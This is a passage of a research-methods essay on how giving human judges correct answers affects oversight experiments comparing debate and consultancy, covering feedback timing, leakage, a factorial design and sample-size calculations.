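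One option is to have judges practise on easy questions and then test them on hard ones. An employer is in a similar position, with answers only to problems people have already solved.

The timing of the test matters too, because a benefit measured in the same session as the training, as in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, may fade. An oversight researcher could ask half of the test questions on the last day of practice and the other half at least a week later.

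### Summaries of a block

A judge might get a block summary that reads, "You were right on 15 of the last 20 questions, and your average confidence was 90%." She learns that she is overconfident without learning the answer to any question. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff improved people's calibration this way, with summaries of 200 judgments.

The blocks have to be long enough to keep individual answers hidden, because a summary that reports a perfect score reveals every answer in the block. A judge who is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of a perfect score on five questions, but only about a 1% chance on 20. Even in a long block, splitting the summary by confidence level can reveal answers, as in "You were right on all three answers you rated at 95%."

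Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, compared feedback after every response with a summary after every six. In five experiments, university students sorted 600 images into two categories by trial and error. Students with immediate feedback heard a high tone after each correct response and a low tone after each mistake. The others responded to six images in a row, then heard all their high tones followed by all their low tones, so they could tell how many mistakes they had made but not which responses were wrong.

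The table shows accuracy over the last 100 images in four of the five experiments. Where a cell has several figures, each comes from a different experiment. The remaining experiment used lines for both two-feature tasks, and average accuracy across the two was 82% with immediate feedback and 71% with summaries.

| What decides the category | Images | Feedback after each response | Feedback after six responses |
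|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, such as size | Rectangles of dots | 85% | 84% |
| Two features, with a rule that is easy to state | Lines | 82% | 74% |
| Two features, with a rule that is easy to state | Rectangles of dots | 76%, 75% | 72%, 72% |
| Two features, combined in a way that is hard to put into words | Rectangles of dots | 82%, 84%, 82% | 71%, 70%, 70% |

The summaries lowered students' scores by 11 to 14 percentage points on the rule that was hard to put into words, and by about 8 points on the easily stated rule for lines (for example, short upright lines belong in one category and all other lines in the second). The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

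These averages probably understate the harm. Edmunds and colleagues excluded students who were still below 60% at the end, of whom 59 had received summaries and 13 immediate feedback. The summaries also seem to have slowed students down at first on the task with one relevant feature, but they caught up by the end. The researchers had not planned that comparison and have not repeated it. If the result is real, it matters for oversight because judges usually make dozens of judgments, not 600.

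Some of what a judge learns is easy to state, such as "let both debaters reply before deciding". She may also develop a feel for dishonest arguments from many small signs that she could not list. By analogy with the sorting tasks, summaries might be enough to teach the easily stated lesson but not to develop that feel. The analogy is loose, though. Edmunds and colleagues found that how much summaries reduced accuracy depended on the type of image as well as the type of rule, and neither of the two main theories of category learning easily explains the whole pattern. They also measured accuracy only while the feedback continued, so they don't know what students would have retained after it stopped.

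Summaries of six responses arrive later than immediate feedback and do not identify the mistakes. The experiments changed timing and detail together, so they cannot show which change did the harm. An oversight researcher could find out by adding a group of judges who receive the individual answers at the end of each block.

### Answers that arrive late

Even a short delay in feedback can prevent people from learning some tasks. *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* describes a 2003 experiment by Maddox and colleagues in which people practiced sorting images into categories. Accuracy rose with practice when feedback came half a second after the response, but people showed no sign of learning when it came after 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds.

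Those participants saw a masking pattern during the wait, which made it hard to keep the image in mind. A judge in an oversight experiment can reread the debate, so a delay of a few seconds should matter much less. After a week, she would have trouble remembering why she chose her answer. Researchers can help by asking her to write down her main reason when she judges, then showing her that note, her stated probability and the transcript together with the correct answer.

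When answers are delayed, judges have fewer of them to learn from as they work through the questions. Suppose the answer to each question arrives 20 questions later. Before question 40, a judge in the delayed group has seen 19 answers, while a judge who gets immediate feedback has seen 39. If the delayed group does worse on that question, it may be because they have seen fewer answers rather than because the answers came late. Researchers can separate the two explanations by testing both groups on new questions after they have seen every practice answer.

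This design resembles real oversight more closely than immediate feedback does, but real overseers will mostly learn about errors that cause visible trouble. To imitate that, the experimenter would have to hide most of the errors a judge has accepted, which would teach the judge to be overconfident.

### Answers to a random fraction

An employer might pay specialists to check one in ten of an overseer's judgments. Picking them at random gives the overseer feedback on her confident judgments as well as her doubtful ones. Researchers can imitate these spot checks by drawing a random number for each judgment and revealing the answer if the number falls below a threshold. They should draw the number only after the overseer has committed to her judgment, because she may take more care over questions she knows they will check.

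A judge who makes 200 judgments, each with a 10% chance of being checked, will see only about 20 correct answers, and even fewer for the judgments she is most confident about. Researchers could instead pool the checks from 20 such judges and tell them all how accurate the group was. If true accuracy is 80%, the typical error in measured accuracy falls from about 9 percentage points with 20 answers to about 2 with 400, but the group's accuracy may not match any one judge's.

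Random checks also let researchers compare the judgments each judge makes just after seeing an answer with those she makes just after a question whose answer was withheld. A difference would show that answers have an immediate effect, perhaps because discovering a mistake makes her read the next debate more carefully. The comparison would miss most long-term learning, since a useful lesson from question 3 would help her on all later questions, whether or not they follow a revealed answer.

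The movement experiments described earlier had mixed results on whether feedback after half of the attempts works as well as feedback after every attempt, and they provide little evidence about judging arguments.

### No answers until the end

Researchers who want to measure how judges perform without feedback can withhold all the correct answers until the study ends. The main risk is that a judge misunderstands the task and never finds out. For example, she might think the probability she enters is for option A when it is for the option she chose. Practice examples with invented facts can catch this kind of mistake without giving feedback on real questions.

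Researchers who want no feedback during a study should still reveal the answers afterwards, for ethical reasons. Dishonest debaters and consultants try to make participants believe false things and sometimes succeed. A participant who leaves with a false belief about a medicine could act on it.

Experimenters who reveal answers after the study should wait until the last judge has finished. A judge who gets the answers after her own final session could pass them on to someone who is still working. Even in studies with one judgment per person, such as that of Carro and colleagues, a participant who learns the answer could post it online, where later participants might find it.

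### Leakage

An answer leaks when it helps a judge with another question for reasons unrelated to judging well. Suppose a judge learns that the captain in a story abandoned his ship because the cargo was alive. If a later question asks what the ship was carrying, she already knows the answer, so her correct judgment isn't evidence that the debate helped her.

Leakage is especially harmful in an experiment on feedback, because judges who see more answers benefit more from leakage. Suppose researchers reuse each story for several questions and show the answers to only half of the judges. That half will do better on the later questions even if the answers teach them nothing about how to judge. The researchers would then mistake leakage for a benefit of feedback.

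Michael and colleagues allowed each judge only one question per story and reviewed a story as a group only after it was finished. To make this practical, they usually asked two or three people to read each story and act as debaters, then found enough questions for everyone else to judge one each. This reduced the reading per debate and made it easy to see when a story was finished.

Limiting each judge to one question per story also prevents leaks from the debates themselves. Debaters quote the story to support their claims, so a judge who returned to the same story would remember passages from the first debate. The drawback is that researchers need a different story for every judgment a person makes.

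Under these rules, participants could still have talked privately. Michael and colleagues showed each judge the correct answer as soon as her session ended, when others might still have had to judge the same story. They also ran more than one debate on some questions. The participants all worked at the same university, and most belonged to its debate team. Nothing suggests that they shared answers, but the safeguard depended on their discretion. Researchers could avoid relying on it by withholding a story's answers until everyone has judged it, although judges would then have to wait for feedback.

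If an experiment compares judges who see the answers with judges who do not, conversations between the two groups can shrink the measured effect of feedback. A judge who has seen the answers might tell a colleague in the other group that consultants often lie about missing evidence, and the colleague would then improve too. Recruiting judges who do not know each other makes this less likely. Researchers can also ask all the judges at the end whether they discussed the task.

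Judges can also pick up clues from how researchers run the sessions. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write their speeches, so they showed the judge both speeches only when both were ready. Without this, judges who saw the correct answers could have learned to vote against the slower debater.

A similar clue arises if researchers give every judge exactly ten honest and ten dishonest consultants. A judge who has seen the answers and counted nine dishonest consultants among the first 12 knows that seven of the remaining eight are honest. Researchers can prevent this by tossing a coin for each question to decide whether the consultant will be honest. Some judges will then meet more dishonest consultants than others, but researchers can correct for that by calculating accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaging the two.

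### An experiment to measure the effect

To find out what answers do to judges, researchers could vary the answers and the protocol independently, in what statisticians call a factorial experiment. It would run as follows:

1. Researchers randomly assign each judge to debate or consultancy, and to practice with answers or without them. This makes four groups.
2. Everyone practises on the same 20 questions. After each judgment, half of the judges see the correct answer and reread the transcript. The others reread the transcript for the same length of time without seeing the answer.
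3. A week later, everyone uses the same protocol as before to judge 20 questions about new stories, and nobody sees an answer.
4. When the last judge has finished, the researchers send everyone all the answers.

Only the third step counts towards the main results. Since no judge sees the correct answers at that stage, any difference between the groups must come from what judges learned or from habits they formed during practice. Judges state probabilities throughout, so the researchers can compare calibration and discrimination as well as accuracy. The researchers can also use the hidden answer key to pay all judges for accuracy, which keeps the incentives equal.

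Suppose the test gave these results:

| Practice | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without answers | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| With answers | 86% | 86% | 0 points |
| Gain from answers | 2 points | 12 points | |

The main effect of feedback is the average gain over the two protocols:

(2 + 12) / 2 = 7 points.

The interaction is the change in debate's lead when judges have practised with answers:

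0 − 10 = −10 points.

Subtracting the gain in consultancy from the gain in debate gives the same figure, 2 − 12 = −10. Researchers need to report both this difference and the main effect. The main effect alone would suggest that answers help judges by about seven points, although judges of debates gained only two. If answers raised accuracy by five points in debate and lowered it by five in consultancy, the main effect would be zero even though answers changed accuracy in both settings.

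In this example, debate works better than consultancy for overseers who have not practised with answers, but the two work equally well for overseers who have.

### How many judgments the experiment needs

The accuracies that Michael and colleagues measured in debates and consultancies between humans, 84% and 74%, make a useful benchmark. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

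n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgments in each group. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The terms in square brackets measure how much the two results vary by chance. For 84% and 74%, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.134 + 0.192) / 0.10² ≈ 257.

The study by Michael and colleagues included 154 debates and 96 consultancies between humans. If the true accuracies were 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy, a study of that size would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

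Detecting a 10-point change in debate's lead takes many more judgments. The lead with answers and the lead without answers each vary by chance, so the difference between them has twice the variance of either one. Each group therefore has to be twice as large:

n = 7.85 × 2 × (0.134 + 0.192) / 0.10² ≈ 513.

The design also has four groups instead of two, so it needs about 2,050 judgments in total, compared with 514 for the simple comparison. This assumes that the results vary as much as they would with accuracies of 84% and 74% under both kinds of practice. In the example above, about 446 judgments per group would be enough, because results vary less when accuracy is closer to 100%.

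Detecting an average gain takes far fewer judgments than detecting an interaction of the same size. A researcher with a smaller budget could therefore still measure whether answers help on average, but would be unlikely to find out whether they change the comparison between protocols.

### Why repeated judgments count for less

These numbers apply when every judgment comes from a different person. If one unusually skilled judge makes 20 judgments, her skill makes all 20 more likely to be correct, so they provide less evidence about the protocol than single judgments from 20 people would.

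The standard correction multiplies the required number of judgments by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person in the same group. When ρ is 0, judges are all equally good and repeated judgments count in full. When ρ is 1, each judge is always right or always wrong, so asking her a second question adds nothing.

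The statistical model that Michael and colleagues fitted suggests a ρ of roughly 0.06, averaged over debate and human consultancy. They estimated that judges' general skill had a variance of 0.2 on the log-odds scale, and that skill at human consultancy in particular added a further 0.3. With these variances, judges one standard deviation below and above the average would be right in about 78% and 90% of debates, and in about 61% and 87% of consultancies.

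The table applies that correlation to the experiment with four groups.

| Judgments per person in the test | Judgments per group | Judges per group | Judges in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 513 | 513 | 2,052 |
| 5 | 636 | 128 | 512 |
| 10 | 790 | 79 | 316 |
| 20 | 1,098 | 55 | 220 |
| 40 | 1,713 | 43 | 172 |

Asking each person for more judgments reduces the number of judges needed, but the reduction soon gets smaller. Going from 20 judgments per person to 40 reduces the number of judges by 48 and adds more than 2,400 judgments in total. The experiment needs at least 31 judges per group, no matter how many judgments each person makes.

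These figures are only a starting point, because Michael and colleagues had 19 judges, too few to measure differences between people precisely. If ρ were 0.1, the experiment would need about 75 judges per group at 20 judgments each, rather than 55. Researchers could estimate ρ better from a pilot study.

Questions can cause the same problem. If one story is easy to lie about, the judgments on it will tend to be wrong together. Michael and colleagues looked for this and found no clear evidence that the choice of story or question largely determined the result, but they had fewer than three human debates per story on average. Giving all four groups the same test questions keeps the comparison fair but doesn't ensure that the results apply to other questions, so the test should draw on many stories.

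Letting each judge use both protocols would reduce the number of people needed. A generally skilled judge would raise the results for debate and consultancy equally, so her skill would cancel out when researchers calculated debate's lead over consultancy. But lessons from one protocol could carry over to the other. For instance, a judge who learns from the answers how consultants lie may become better at spotting lies in debates, which would make the effect of answers on the two protocols look more similar than it is.

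Researchers can't reduce the number of judges they need by having each judge practice both with and without answers in a random order, because a judge who has seen the answers can no longer serve as one who hasn't.

### What a paper should report

Readers can judge how feedback may have affected a result only if the paper describes it. Many of the uncertainties in earlier oversight experiments come from details that would have taken a sentence or two to report. A paper should include:

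- **What judges saw.** Correct answers, scores, ranks and comments from other people can have different effects, so "judges received feedback" is too vague.
- **When they saw it.** The paper should make clear whether feedback continued during the study judgments, and how long after practice the test took place.
- **How many answers each judge had seen** before each study judgment, separately for each protocol. Readers can then check whether judges came to one protocol with more experience.
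- **How the practice questions differed from the study questions** in source, subject and difficulty, and whether the same debaters or AI models took part in both.
- **How the researchers prevented leakage.** This includes how many questions each judge answered about the same passage, whether judges could talk to each other, and when they could discuss finished questions.
- **Accuracy early and late in the study**, as well as the overall average.
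- **Who dropped out and whom the researchers excluded**, by group.
- **How many revealed answers were disputed or wrong.**

The figures on dropouts and exclusions matter because feedback can affect who remains in the results. In the sorting experiments, Edmunds and colleagues excluded far more students from the groups with delayed feedback. An oversight study that dropped judges for low accuracy could similarly make a bad feedback policy look harmless. The main analysis should therefore include every assigned judge who took the test, regardless of score.

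Researchers who reveal no answers should say so, because when a paper doesn't mention feedback, readers cannot tell whether judges received none or the paper left it out. A few sentences can cover the essentials: "Judges saw the correct answer after each of 20 practice questions and saw no answers during the test a week later. Each judged one question per story. We sent everyone the answers after the last judge had finished. Of the 110 judges in each condition, four dropped out after practice with answers and nine after practice without them."
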